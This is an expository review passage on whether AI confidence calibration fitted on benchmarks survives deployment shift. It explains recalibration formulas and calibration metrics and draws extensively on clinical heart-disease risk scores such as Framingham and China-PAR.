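# Whether AI confidence calibrated on benchmarks stays calibrated in deployment

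## Calibration, recalibration and the kinds of deployment shift

Probabilities are calibrated when the events they describe happen about as often as predicted. Many AI systems attach a probability to each answer, called the system's confidence. If a system is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The outcome is what later proves true, such as whether the answer was correct or whether a patient had a heart attack.

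People and software act on these numbers. A doctor may prescribe a drug to everyone whose ten-year risk of heart disease exceeds 20%, and a company may send every answer below a certain confidence to a human reviewer. If the probabilities are too high or too low, the doctor may treat patients whose risk is below 20% or miss patients whose risk is above it, and the company may review too few answers or too many.

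Neural networks are often overconfident after training, and developers usually correct this afterwards through post-hoc calibration. They compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), then fit a small correction called a calibration map, which turns raw scores into corrected probabilities without changing the model itself. The setting where developers fit the map is the source, and the setting where they use it is the target. Source and target are rarely alike, because users ask about different things than benchmark authors do and because the world changes. Any such difference in the cases, in the outcome rate or in the relation between cases and outcomes is a deployment shift. Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem, because doctors use risk scores built on patients from one country and decade to assess patients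 from others.

### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The probability on the left depends on which questions arrive, so a system is calibrated only relative to a particular population of questions and can be miscalibrated on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, likewise describes calibration as local to a distribution of cases.

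Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well the scores rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which clinicians also call the C-statistic or C-index. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it for AI confidence as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

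Neither property guarantees the other. Suppose two systems give the same four answers, two of them correct, and differ only in their confidence.

| Answer | Outcome | Confidence of system A | Confidence of system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | correct | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Average | 50% correct | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

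System A gives every correct answer higher confidence than every wrong one, but its confidence averages 96% and half its answers are wrong. System B is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

Real risk scores show a milder version of the same thing. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two British heart-disease scores on 2 million patients. The scores discriminated almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a 20% risk, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, almost twice the 110 that QRISK2 would select.

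### The recalibration formula

Machine learning and epidemiology use the same formula to correct probabilities. It works on logits. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of 0.5 has logit 0 and the scale runs without limit in both directions. With p as the original probability and p′ as the corrected one, the formula is

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p).

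The intercept a adds the same amount to every logit, which moves all probabilities up or down together. The slope b multiplies every logit, which pulls probabilities towards 0.5 if b is below 1 and pushes them towards 0 and 1 if it is above 1. The developer or epidemiologist collects cases with known outcomes and chooses the a and b that make those outcomes most likely. When b is positive, the correction keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

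The common methods differ in which of the two numbers they estimate. Intercept-only updating holds b at 1 and estimates a. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a temperature T, which is equivalent to setting a = 0 and b = 1/T. Platt scaling estimates both a and b, and epidemiologists call the same procedure logistic recalibration. The table applies each method to confidences of 0.95 and 0.60.

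| Correction | a | b | 0.95 becomes | 0.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Intercept-only updating | −0.8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Temperature scaling (T ≈ 1.54) | 0 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Platt scaling (logistic recalibration) | −0.8 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

A probability of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1 and a logit of 2.94. Subtracting 0.8 from the logit gives 2.14, which converts back to a probability of about 0.90. Multiplying the logit by 0.65 instead gives 1.91, or a probability of about 0.87.

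Of the two simple corrections, reducing the intercept lowers the 0.60 answer's confidence by twenty points and the 0.95 answer's by only five, while reducing the slope lowers them by three and eight points. Temperature scaling leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged and keeps everything above 0.5 above it, so no temperature can correct a system whose answers at 60% confidence are right 40% of the time.

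Refitting means estimating all of a model's coefficients again on new data, which can change the ranking as well. This is a small job for a heart-disease score with six risk factors but an enormous one for a language model.

The formula has a history in both fields. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the slope to test whether probabilities for yes-or-no events were calibrated. Cox interpreted a slope below 1 as meaning that the probabilities "vary too much". Medical researchers still use versions of this test. In machine learning, Platt (1999) worked on support vector machines, classifiers whose scores are not probabilities. Platt trained the classifier first and then fitted an S-shaped curve to turn its scores into probabilities.

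Guo and colleagues applied the idea to modern neural networks in 2017, apparently unaware of Cox's precedent, and reduced it to a single parameter, the temperature. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of images in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Fitting the temperature cut the gap to 1.3 points. But they assumed that the fitting and test images came from the same distribution, and that assumption no longer holds in deployment.

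Recalibrating on a small set of questions can backfire. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the system makes no mistakes on the set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every confidence into certainty. A developer who happens to pick 30 easy questions could make an overconfident system even more overconfident.

#### More than two classes

All of this applies to a single probability of being correct. An image classifier or a multiple-choice system has one logit per possible answer, and temperature scaling divides every logit by T before converting them into probabilities that sum to 1. The chosen answer stays the same, but its new confidence depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options. A high temperature pulls confidence towards 1/K, where K is the number of options, instead of towards 0.5.

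Temperature scaling can also change which of two questions has the higher confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with three options. The first input has logits −2, −3 and −3, and the second has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 the confidence is 0.576 for the first and 0.512 for the second. At T = 3 it is 0.411 for the first and 0.428 for the second. Raising the temperature reduces confidence less for the second input, which has one close alternative and one very unlikely one, than for the first, which has two moderately likely alternatives. Temperature scaling therefore preserves ranking exactly for a single probability of correctness, but only approximately for the top confidence among many classes.

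#### Two meanings of "intercept"

Researchers can also use the formula to diagnose what is wrong with the original probabilities, by fitting a and b to outcomes from the target. If a = 0 and b = 1, there is no miscalibration that the formula can correct. For example, *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival* tested a score that predicts whether the heart restarts after a cardiac arrest outside hospital, using patients in Chiayi City, Taiwan. The intercept a was +0.71, so the true odds were about twice the predicted odds. The slope b was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.18), so there was no clear sign that the spread of the predictions was wrong.

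Published intercepts are easy to misread because researchers estimate them in two ways, both described in *Towards reliable predictive analytics* (De Cock Campo, 2023). The first method estimates the intercept a and the slope b together. The resulting intercept describes only what happens at an original probability of 0.5, where the logit is zero and the slope has no effect. The second method fixes the slope at 1 and estimates only the intercept, which then measures whether probabilities are too high or too low on average. Epidemiologists call this property calibration-in-the-large.

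The two intercepts can differ widely. Suppose a system gives half its answers at 0.95 confidence and half at 0.90, and about 87% of the first group and 81% of the second are right. The joint fit gives a slope of 0.65 and an intercept of zero. With the slope held at 1, the intercept is about −0.87. The system is overconfident by more than eight percentage points on average, which someone who saw only the zero intercept might miss.

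A simpler summary of the average is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events observed divided by the number predicted. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimated risk. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, note that the ratio is closely related to the intercept with the slope held at 1.

### Measuring how good the probabilities are

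The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if it occurred and 0 if not:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. The score usefully combines calibration and discrimination, but you can't tell from a single score which of the two is at fault. In the four-answer table, system A ranks the answers perfectly but scores 0.44, while system B gives 50% to everything and scores 0.25. After a good recalibration, system A would easily beat system B.

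The expected calibration error (ECE) aims at calibration alone. It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. System B has an ECE of zero, and this is one reason why Afrin and Shihab treat ECE as secondary to the Brier score.

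The ECE depends on where the bins lie, because wide bins let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 0.62 confidence, of which 72 are right, and 100 at 0.68, of which 58 are right. A bin from 0.6 to 0.7 holds all 200, with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 65%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.65 raises the ECE to 0.10.

Very narrow bins overstate miscalibration. If each bin contained one answer, a perfectly calibrated system that always gave 80% would have a gap of 0.2 for every right answer and 0.8 for every wrong one, for an ECE of 0.32. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins on test sets of mostly thousands of items, while Afrin and Shihab used four bins for 24 test items per task. ECE figures from the two studies are not really comparable, and a difference of a point or two between papers may come from the binning.

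Epidemiologists more often report the intercept and slope, or draw a smooth curve of observed frequency against predicted risk. Van Calster and colleagues rank these checks by strictness. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall event rate. Weak calibration also requires the right spread of predicted risks, as judged by the intercept and slope. Moderate calibration requires predicted and observed risk to match at each level of risk, which is the definition at the start of this section. Strong calibration requires them to match for every combination of patient characteristics, which they call utopian. A model with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 can still fail moderate calibration, because its curve can bend away from the diagonal.

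The stricter checks need more data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a calibration curve. Snell and colleagues found in simulations that these numbers are often too small for precise estimates.

### Three kinds of deployment shift

What happens to a calibration map at the target depends on what has changed. Researchers usually distinguish three pure cases.

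In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the relation between case and outcome stays the same. A clinic in a retirement town sees older patients than the hospital where researchers built a risk score, but a 70-year-old smoker with a given blood pressure runs the same risk in both places. Similarly, users may ask a question-answering system a larger share of arithmetic questions than the benchmark contained, while it is just as accurate on them as it was on the benchmark.

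The calibration map may become inaccurate under this shift, even though nothing about any individual case has changed, because its only input is the confidence, and one confidence value can cover several kinds of case. For example, a system might be right on 90% of the history questions and 70% of the arithmetic questions it answers with 80% confidence. If the benchmark has equal numbers of both at that confidence, the 80% is correct on average. If nine in ten deployment questions at that confidence are arithmetic, accuracy falls to 72%.

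In label shift, the outcome rate changes, but the cases within each outcome look the same as before. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of university hospitals, which may treat more patients with the disease than regional hospitals do. This is pure label shift if sick patients look the same in both kinds of hospital and healthy patients do too. Label shift can also occur when a language model grades another model's answers. If a weaker model starts supplying the answers, fewer will be correct, but the correct and incorrect answers may each look much like the previous model's.

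Adjusting the intercept corrects exactly for label shift. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an answer is correct, given its features, equal the overall odds of correctness multiplied by the ratio of how common such an answer is among correct answers to how common it is among wrong ones. Label shift changes only the overall odds, so every logit moves by the same amount, logit(new accuracy) − logit(old accuracy). If accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, that amount is −0.98, and a confidence that was calibrated at 0.95 should now be 0.88.

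In conditional shift, the same case has a different chance of the outcome than before, and a change in the overall outcome rate alone does not explain the difference. For example, a language model may answer questions about a software library well until the library's developers rename half its functions. Its accuracy then falls, even though the questions and its confidence stay the same.

*A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts long hospital stays after minimally invasive aortic repair. At the original hospital, its calibration was close to perfect, with an intercept of 0.005 and a slope of 1.007. At a second hospital the intercept was 1.633, so the odds of a long stay were about five times what the model predicted. The paper lists differences in discharge policy and in care before and after surgery as possible explanations, and either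 could keep the same patient in the hospital longer. It also lists referral patterns, which would bring in different patients, so the shift may not be purely conditional.

Such mixtures are probably the norm. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting blocked coronary arteries. The disease was present in 31% of the model's source patients and 44% of 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. If only the outcome rate had changed, a model calibrated at its source would have given risks that were too low in Innsbruck. This model's risks were too high (intercept −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63), so something else must have been wrong as well.

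Afrin and Shihab found that shifts between real language tasks, such as from mathematics to summarization, also fitted neither label shift nor covariate shift. When they created each kind of shift artificially, the matching correction helped with label shift and with strong covariate shift. On the natural shifts, the covariate correction made no difference, and the label correction gave worse results than the raw scores in about half of the cases. This doesn't prove that the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed, because the texts of any two tasks overlapped so little that the covariate correction could hardly have worked.

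Any of these shifts can happen over time, even if the model stays in the same setting. An unchanged model's loss of calibration over time is called calibration drift. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery. As patients and surgical practice changed, EuroSCORE came to predict more than double the observed mortality.

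### Four views on whether calibration carries over

Researchers in the two fields draw different lessons from this. Some think resetting the average is enough. *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (van Daalen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supports this view, reporting that risk factors have similar relative effects across populations while average risk differs. Others argue that nobody can know in advance what a new setting will change, so calibration must be tested in each one before anyone relies on it. A more optimistic view, found mainly in AI research, is that models can learn to produce confidence estimates that are already calibrated on tasks they were not trained on. Researchers who start from cases like EuroSCORE argue that calibration deteriorates over time even in a setting where it once held, and that only continual updating will preserve it.

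## The view that resetting the average risk is enough

Van Daalen and colleagues explain that any heart-disease score combines the average risk in the population with a set of relative risks, which determine how much a person's risk rises with age, blood pressure, cholesterol and so on. For example, a relative risk of 1.2 for cholesterol means that each extra unit multiplies the risk by 1.2.

The case for resetting only the average is that average risk varies much more from place to place than relative risks do. Smoking and high blood pressure damage arteries in much the same way everywhere, so the relative risks should hold in a new country, and the score should still rank its patients correctly. The average risk also depends on diet, medical care and other things that most scores don't measure, so it differs between countries and changes over time. If this is right, doctors abroad can keep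 the score and replace only its average. Much of the early evidence comes from the Framingham score.

### The Framingham score outside Framingham

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of one Massachusetts town since 1948, and later their adult children. Its researchers measured people's risk factors, recorded who went on to develop heart disease, and used the results to build equations that predict an individual's risk. The participants were mostly white and middle class, but doctors' organisations in Britain and the rest of Europe adopted the equations.

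In January 1999 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute held a workshop to find out whether the equations worked for other Americans. *Summary of National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Workshop on Cardiovascular Risk*, by Grundy, D'Agostino and colleagues, lists three questions that the researchers asked about other cohorts (groups of people followed over time): whether each risk factor had the same relative effect as in Framingham, whether the equations discriminated as well as a model built from the cohort's own data, and whether they predicted the right absolute risk.

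In a study of middle-aged Americans, the relative effects were similar to Framingham's, except that high blood pressure raised risk more in black participants. The absolute risks needed no adjustment for black or white people. However, the equations overestimated risk by about 25% among Japanese American men in Honolulu, and also overestimated it among men in Puerto Rico. After the researchers adjusted for the lower rate of new cases in these two cohorts, the equations predicted risk about as well as models built from those cohorts' own data. Grundy and colleagues call the part of risk that is independent of the major risk factors "population baseline absolute risk". They suspected that body fat, exercise, diet, social behaviour and genes all contribute to it, but nobody had measured how much.

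*Validation of the Framingham coronary heart disease prediction scores* (D'Agostino, Grundy and colleagues, 2001) gives detailed results for 23,424 people in six cohorts. Over five years, the equations predicted heart attacks and coronary deaths reasonably well for white and black men and women, but systematically overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. After recalibration to each group's own risk factors and incidence, the equations worked well for these groups too. The workshop summary differs on Native Americans, for whom it describes the original equations as acceptable.

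The equations did worst in a cohort aged 65 and over. Cholesterol had little predictive power there, while diabetes mattered more than it had in Framingham. Resetting the average risk can't correct for that, because the risk factors' relative effects are different. The workshop's support for the view therefore applies mainly to middle-aged people.

*Predictive accuracy of the Framingham coronary risk score in British men* (Brindle, Emberson and colleagues, 2003) tested the Framingham equations on 6,643 men aged 40 to 59 from 24 towns. The equations predicted that 4.1% of the men would die of coronary heart disease within ten years, but 2.8% did, so the prediction was 47% too high. They also predicted that 16.0% would have a coronary event, fatal or not, but 10.2% did, an overestimate of 57%.

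The predictions were too high by about the same proportion for low-risk and high-risk men, as expected if only the average is wrong. Brindle and colleagues could therefore correct them by dividing every predicted risk by 1.47 for deaths and 1.57 for events. A predicted 5% risk of coronary death became 3.4%. A goodness-of-fit statistic, for which lower values mean closer agreement between predictions and outcomes, fell from 30.2 to 3.4 for deaths and from 155.3 to 24.6 for events. With five or ten risk groups, chance would not normally produce a value as high as 24.6, so the event predictions were much better but still not fully calibrated.

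The overestimation was greater in the south of England, the Midlands and Wales than in Scotland and the north of England, where heart disease was more common. A single British average would therefore be too low for some regions and too high for others.

The correction also changed who qualified for treatment. British policy at the time was to offer treatment to people with a ten-year risk of at least 30%. The original equations put 6.7% of the men in that group, including 106 of the 677 who went on to have a coronary event. The corrected equations put only 0.5% there, including 12 of the 677. The new probabilities were more accurate, but few middle-aged men have a risk of 30%, so the old threshold was now almost useless. Recalibrating a score therefore requires reconsidering its thresholds.

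### Replacing the baseline survival and the means

Many heart-disease scores calculate risk with the formula

risk = 1 − S₀^exp(Σ b(x − x̄)).

Here x is the person's value for a risk factor, such as systolic blood pressure, and x̄ is the average in the source population. b is the logarithm of the relative risk for one extra unit of x. S₀ is the baseline survival, the probability that someone with average risk factors gets through the period, usually ten years, without an event. For this average person every x − x̄ is zero, so the exponent is exp(0) = 1 and the risk is 1 − S₀. For anyone else, the exponent is their hazard (the rate at which events occur) relative to the average person's.

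*Re-calibration methods* summarizes how researchers adapted the Framingham equations for Asia and Spain. They replaced S₀ with one minus the target population's average incidence, and each x̄ with that population's average for that risk factor. They kept the coefficients unchanged, assuming that the effects of the risk factors are "reasonably universal".

Suppose S₀ is 0.95 in the source and 0.98 in the target. A person at twice the average hazard has a risk of 1 − 0.95² = 9.8% in the source and 1 − 0.98² = 4.0% in the target.

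| Hazard relative to the average person | Risk when S₀ = 0.95 | Risk when S₀ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Equal | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Twice | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Four times | 18.5% | 7.8% |

The new S₀ lowers everyone's risk without changing the order, which is nearly the same effect as intercept-only updating. The logit falls by 0.94 between the two columns in the first row and by 1.00 in the last, so subtracting 0.95 from every logit would give almost the same risks. At low risks, dividing every risk by 2.5 would too, which is why Brindle and colleagues could use simple division.

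The means need replacing because the local incidence already reflects local risk factors. Suppose people in the target have lower blood pressure and cholesterol, so the score gives their average member 0.74 times the hazard of the source's average member. If the epidemiologist sets S₀ to 0.98 but keeps the source's means, she counts this advantage twice and gives the target's average person a risk of 1.5% instead of 2%.

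A population's average risk also differs from the risk of its average person. Suppose half of a population has half the average person's hazard and the other half has twice that hazard. With S₀ at 0.98, their risks are 1.0% and 4.0%, which average about 2.5%. If the observed incidence is 2%, S₀ has to be about 0.984. A careful epidemiologist therefore chooses the S₀ that makes the average predicted risk equal the observed incidence.

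### Four scores in 86 cohorts

Pennells, Kaptoge and colleagues (2018), in *Equalization of four cardiovascular risk algorithms after systematic recalibration*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They had data on 360,737 people without cardiovascular disease, from 86 cohorts in 22 countries, mostly in Europe and North America. They left out any cohort whose data had been used to build one of the scores.

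The four scores were a version of the Framingham score, the European SCORE, the American pooled cohort equations and the Reynolds score, which also uses family history and a marker of inflammation. They discriminated about equally well, with C-indices between 0.70 and 0.76 depending on the outcome. For any one outcome, each score's C-index was within about 0.013 of Framingham's.

Their calibration differed far more. On average, SCORE overestimated risk by 52% and the Reynolds score underestimated it by 10%. Errors in individual cohorts ranged from more than 50% too low to more than 400% too high. The year a cohort's members joined explained some of this variation, but broad geographical region didn't explain it systematically, so an epidemiologist who knew only that a population was European could hardly have guessed the right correction.

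Pennells and colleagues then recalibrated all four scores to the incidence and risk factors of the target cohorts. The scores became well calibrated, and their C-indices stayed the same. To estimate the practical effect, the researchers modelled a standard US population aged 40 and over in which everyone with a predicted risk above 7.5% would receive statins. The threshold was 5% for the original version of SCORE, which predicts only fatal events. The researchers assumed that statins would prevent 20% of events.

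| Score | Average error before | High risk before | High risk after | People treated per event prevented, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham | +10% | 32% | 22% | 46 |
| SCORE | +52% | 29% | 22% | 44 |
| Pooled cohort equations | +41% | 39% | 24% | 51 |
| Reynolds | −10% | 32% | 23% | 45 |

The original scores classed 29% to 39% of people as high risk, and the recalibrated ones 22% to 24%. The number of people who would need treatment to prevent one event fell from 44–51 to 37–39. Pennells and colleagues concluded that guideline writers should stop debating which score is best and agree on the need to recalibrate whichever one they use.

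The scores converged partly because their averages were corrected and partly because the "after" column uses a version of the analysis in which all four scores predict the same outcome. SCORE and the Reynolds score originally predicted different ones. This change probably helps to explain why the Reynolds score classed fewer people as high risk after recalibration, even though it had underestimated risk before.

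Treatment was better targeted but prevented fewer events in total. Doctors would have to screen 145 people to prevent one event with the original Framingham score, and 174 with the recalibrated score. For every 100,000 people screened, recalibration would mean about 575 events prevented instead of 690, and 10,000 fewer people on statins. Whether this is an improvement depends on the drug's costs and side effects, and a health service could choose a lower treatment threshold.

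The four scores also still classified many people differently after recalibration. Of the people classed as high risk by at least one score, 58% were high risk on all four before recalibration and 63% were afterwards. For more than a third of these people, treatment would therefore still depend on which score was used, even though the scores had nearly identical average performance.

### How constant are the relative risks?

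If only the average is wrong, the calibration slope in a new population should be close to 1. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* (Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues, 2019) checked this by reviewing 112 tests of three American risk scores. The pooled observed-to-expected ratios ran from 0.58 to 0.79, so the scores predicted between 27% and 72% more events than occurred. The slopes were still close to 1, except for the pooled cohort equations in women, at about 0.8. Damen and colleagues concluded that most of the miscalibration came from differences in baseline risk. This review is probably the best evidence for the view, because it covers many populations and tests the spread of the predictions separately from their average.

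Other evidence is less favourable to this view. The Diverse Populations Collaborative Group (2002), in *Prediction of mortality from coronary heart disease among diverse populations*, compared 16 studies with about 162,000 participants. The relative risks for age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes varied between studies by more than chance would explain. The AUROC also varied, from 0.60 to 0.80. But when the researchers applied models from different studies to the same population, the AUROCs were very similar. The differences in AUROC therefore seem to have come mainly from the populations, some of which were harder to rank with any model.

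Fairly large errors in the relative risks can leave the ranking mostly intact, partly because all these scores depend heavily on age. In Framingham, age alone gave an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.78 for the full model. Two scores can give cholesterol different weights and still rank most 70-year-olds above most 45-year-olds.

Resetting the average risk can still leave a model miscalibrated. If every risk factor has a weaker effect in the target population than in the source, the model may still rank people correctly, but its calibration slope is below 1, and resetting the average doesn't change that. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* reports one recalibration for men in the Kailuan population in China that corrected the average almost perfectly but left a slope of about 0.65.

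*Cardiovascular risk prediction in type 2 diabetes* (Dziopa, Asselbergs and colleagues, 2022) found even lower slopes. It tested 22 scores, nine of them built for people with diabetes, on 168,871 British patients recently diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. For cardiovascular disease, the slopes ranged from 0.38 to 0.74. With a slope of 0.38, if a score gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the real odds are only about 2.4 times as high.

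They corrected the scores by re-estimating each one's intercept and slope in a 10% sample (16,887 patients). When they tested the corrected scores on the other 151,984 patients, the slopes ranged from 0.96 to 1.04. The same procedure let them use the scores for outcomes that most were not built to predict. For example, the British QRISK3 score predicted heart failure with a slope of 1.09 after recalibration.

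The repair was simple but required adjusting two numbers, because changing only the average would have left the predictions of all 22 scores too extreme. The study therefore supports a looser version of the view, in which the coefficients keep their relative sizes but may all need to shrink by the same factor. The scores still discriminated poorly, with C-statistics of only 0.62 to 0.67 for cardiovascular disease.

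Pennells and colleagues recalibrated with incidence rates for separate age groups. Unlike a single average, these rates can show whether predicted risk rises too steeply with age. Their results are therefore strong evidence for simple recalibration, but weaker evidence that one new average would have been enough.

### What the view predicts for AI

An AI system's confidence corresponds to a patient's predicted risk, and its accuracy in deployment corresponds to the incidence in the target population. The relative odds of being correct at different confidence levels correspond to the coefficients. On this view, a calibration map fitted on a benchmark needs only a new average accuracy. For example, on the benchmark, the odds of being correct are about 13 times as high at 95% confidence as at 60%. If the view is right, that ratio will stay the same even if users' questions are harder than the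 benchmark's.

Suppose a system gives half its answers at 95% confidence and half at 60%, for an average of 77.5%. The developer grades a random sample of real answers and finds that 65% are correct. Intercept-only updating with the earlier value of −0.8 lowers the two confidences to about 90% and 40%, which average 65%. If the view is right, accuracy will match the new confidence within each group as well as on average.

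The accuracies could instead be 80% and 50%, which also average 65%. The odds would then differ by a factor of 4 instead of 13, and the corrected confidence would be ten points too high for one group and ten points too low for the other. The overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so the developer would have to grade enough answers in each group to notice.

Critics can object that the medical studies tested the scores under favorable conditions. Brindle and colleagues calculated their divisors from the same men on whom they tested the corrected score, so the average was bound to be right. Only the good fit at different levels of risk was a real finding. Pennells and colleagues also recalibrated with data from the target cohorts, and acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the benefit. Dziopa and colleagues tested on separate patients, but these came from the same population as the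 patients used for recalibration. These studies don't show that a score will be calibrated when it is first used in a new country, and the errors of more than 400% in some cohorts suggest that it may be badly wrong.

Supporters can accept all of this, because they claim only that recalibration takes less data and time than building a new score. A new heart-disease score requires a large cohort and many years of follow-up. According to Pennells and colleagues, recalibration can work with only a population's event rates and average risk factors, which health authorities could collect and update regularly. When individual data are available, Dziopa and colleagues estimate that 100 to 200 cases are often enough. Van Daalen and colleagues recommend the approach particularly for poorer countries, which often have no large cohorts of their own. These countries can take the relative risks from places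 with plenty of data and the average risk from local statistics, as the World Health Organization already does in its regional risk charts.

The reply is persuasive for medicine, and it partly applies to AI. A developer who grades 400 randomly chosen answers can estimate an accuracy of around 65% to within about five percentage points, for a tiny fraction of the cost of retraining the model. But health authorities already count heart attacks and deaths, whereas nobody routinely counts an AI system's wrong answers. Someone has to grade the answers, and difficult questions may require an expert. A company that sells one model to fifty clients would probably need fifty graded samples, because a correction that suits one client's questions could be badly wrong for another's.

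## The view that calibration must be tested in every new setting

Some epidemiologists think calibration describes a model in a particular setting, which includes the people being assessed, how they are measured, and when. On this view, a good result in one hospital is evidence about that hospital, so doctors elsewhere need to run their own test before they rely on the model's probabilities. Likewise, the company with fifty clients does need fifty graded samples, and fifty good results still wouldn't establish that the model is calibrated for the fifty-first client.

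Medical researchers distinguish internal validation, which tests a model on patients from its source population, from external validation, which tests it on patients from another place or a later period. They often call a model "validated" after one successful external test. The bluntest objection comes from Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), who argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that such a test shows only how the model performed in one place and period, and that nobody can ever definitively declare a model externally valid. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, dislike the word "validated" because it suggests a yes-or-no verdict, when the purpose is to measure how well a model performs. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*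 warns that readers may even take the word as approval to use the model on patients.

By these definitions, the usual test of an AI calibration map is internal. Guo and colleagues, for example, fitted the temperature on some of a benchmark's images and tested it on others. Debray and colleagues consider a random split of one dataset a weak test, because the two parts differ only by chance.

### Why one good result is not enough

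Patients differ between hospitals even when the hospitals use the same admission criteria. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialised cancer centres and in 10% elsewhere. A model calibrated at the specialised centres could easily overestimate risk at the others.

They also cite a test of a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled observed-to-expected ratio was 0.65, so the model predicted about 50% more deaths than occurred. But the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the ratio for a new cohort should fall, ran from 0.23 to 1.89. Actual deaths in a new hospital could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted number to nearly double it. Multiplying every predicted risk by 0.65 to correct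 for the average error might well make the predictions there worse.

Measurement practices also differ. In another ovarian study, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that uses this variable can therefore receive different inputs for the same patient depending on who records them. Measuring more carefully in a new setting doesn't necessarily help, because the model's coefficients were fitted to the careless measurements in its development data.

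A deep-learning model that detected hip fractures from X-rays had a C-statistic of 0.78 in the original test, but only 0.52, barely better than chance, when researchers compared patients matched on personal characteristics and on hospital variables such as the scanner model. The system had apparently learned which scanners were used more often for patients with fractures. Its probabilities would be unreliable at a hospital that used its scanners differently.

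Patients, measurements and treatments also change over time, so even a local test eventually goes out of date. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from dozens of places would be reassuring, but say that such results would not guarantee good ones in the next place. They advise more testing, including a local study before a hospital starts using a model.

### One Chinese score in four Chinese cohorts

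China-PAR is a risk score for heart disease and stroke. Researchers built it in 2016 from Chinese cohorts because Western scores seemed to suit China poorly, and Chinese guidelines adopted it in 2019. If one correction per country were enough, China-PAR should work throughout China.

*Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested the China-PAR risk score on 79,497 people in the Kailuan cohort. There were 18% fewer events than predicted among men and 48% fewer among women. The paper contrasts this with the CHERRY study of 226,406 people in Yinzhou, a developed area in the south-east, where China-PAR underestimated risk by 20% in men and 40% in women. If doctors in Yinzhou had applied a correction based on the Kailuan results, they would have roughly halved women's predicted risks when they needed to raise them by about two thirds.

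In *External validation of three atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk equations in rural areas*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2020) followed 3,347 Uyghur and Kazakh villagers in Xinjiang, China. Over five years, the China-PAR equations predicted 5% more cardiovascular events than occurred among men, but 23% fewer than occurred among women. The American pooled cohort equations predicted about half as many events as occurred among men and 30% as many as occurred among women.

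Some of these differences may come from how researchers counted events. The Kailuan study counted only heart attacks and strokes caused by blocked arteries, and may have missed some of those, while the Xinjiang study also counted strokes caused by bleeding. A narrower definition produces fewer events, which makes any score look too high. This supports local testing, since a hospital that defines the outcome differently will need different probabilities.

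Jiang and colleagues then recalibrated both China-PAR and the American equations by substituting the cohort's own incidence and average risk-factor levels. They measured the remaining error with a goodness-of-fit statistic, where a lower value means a better fit.

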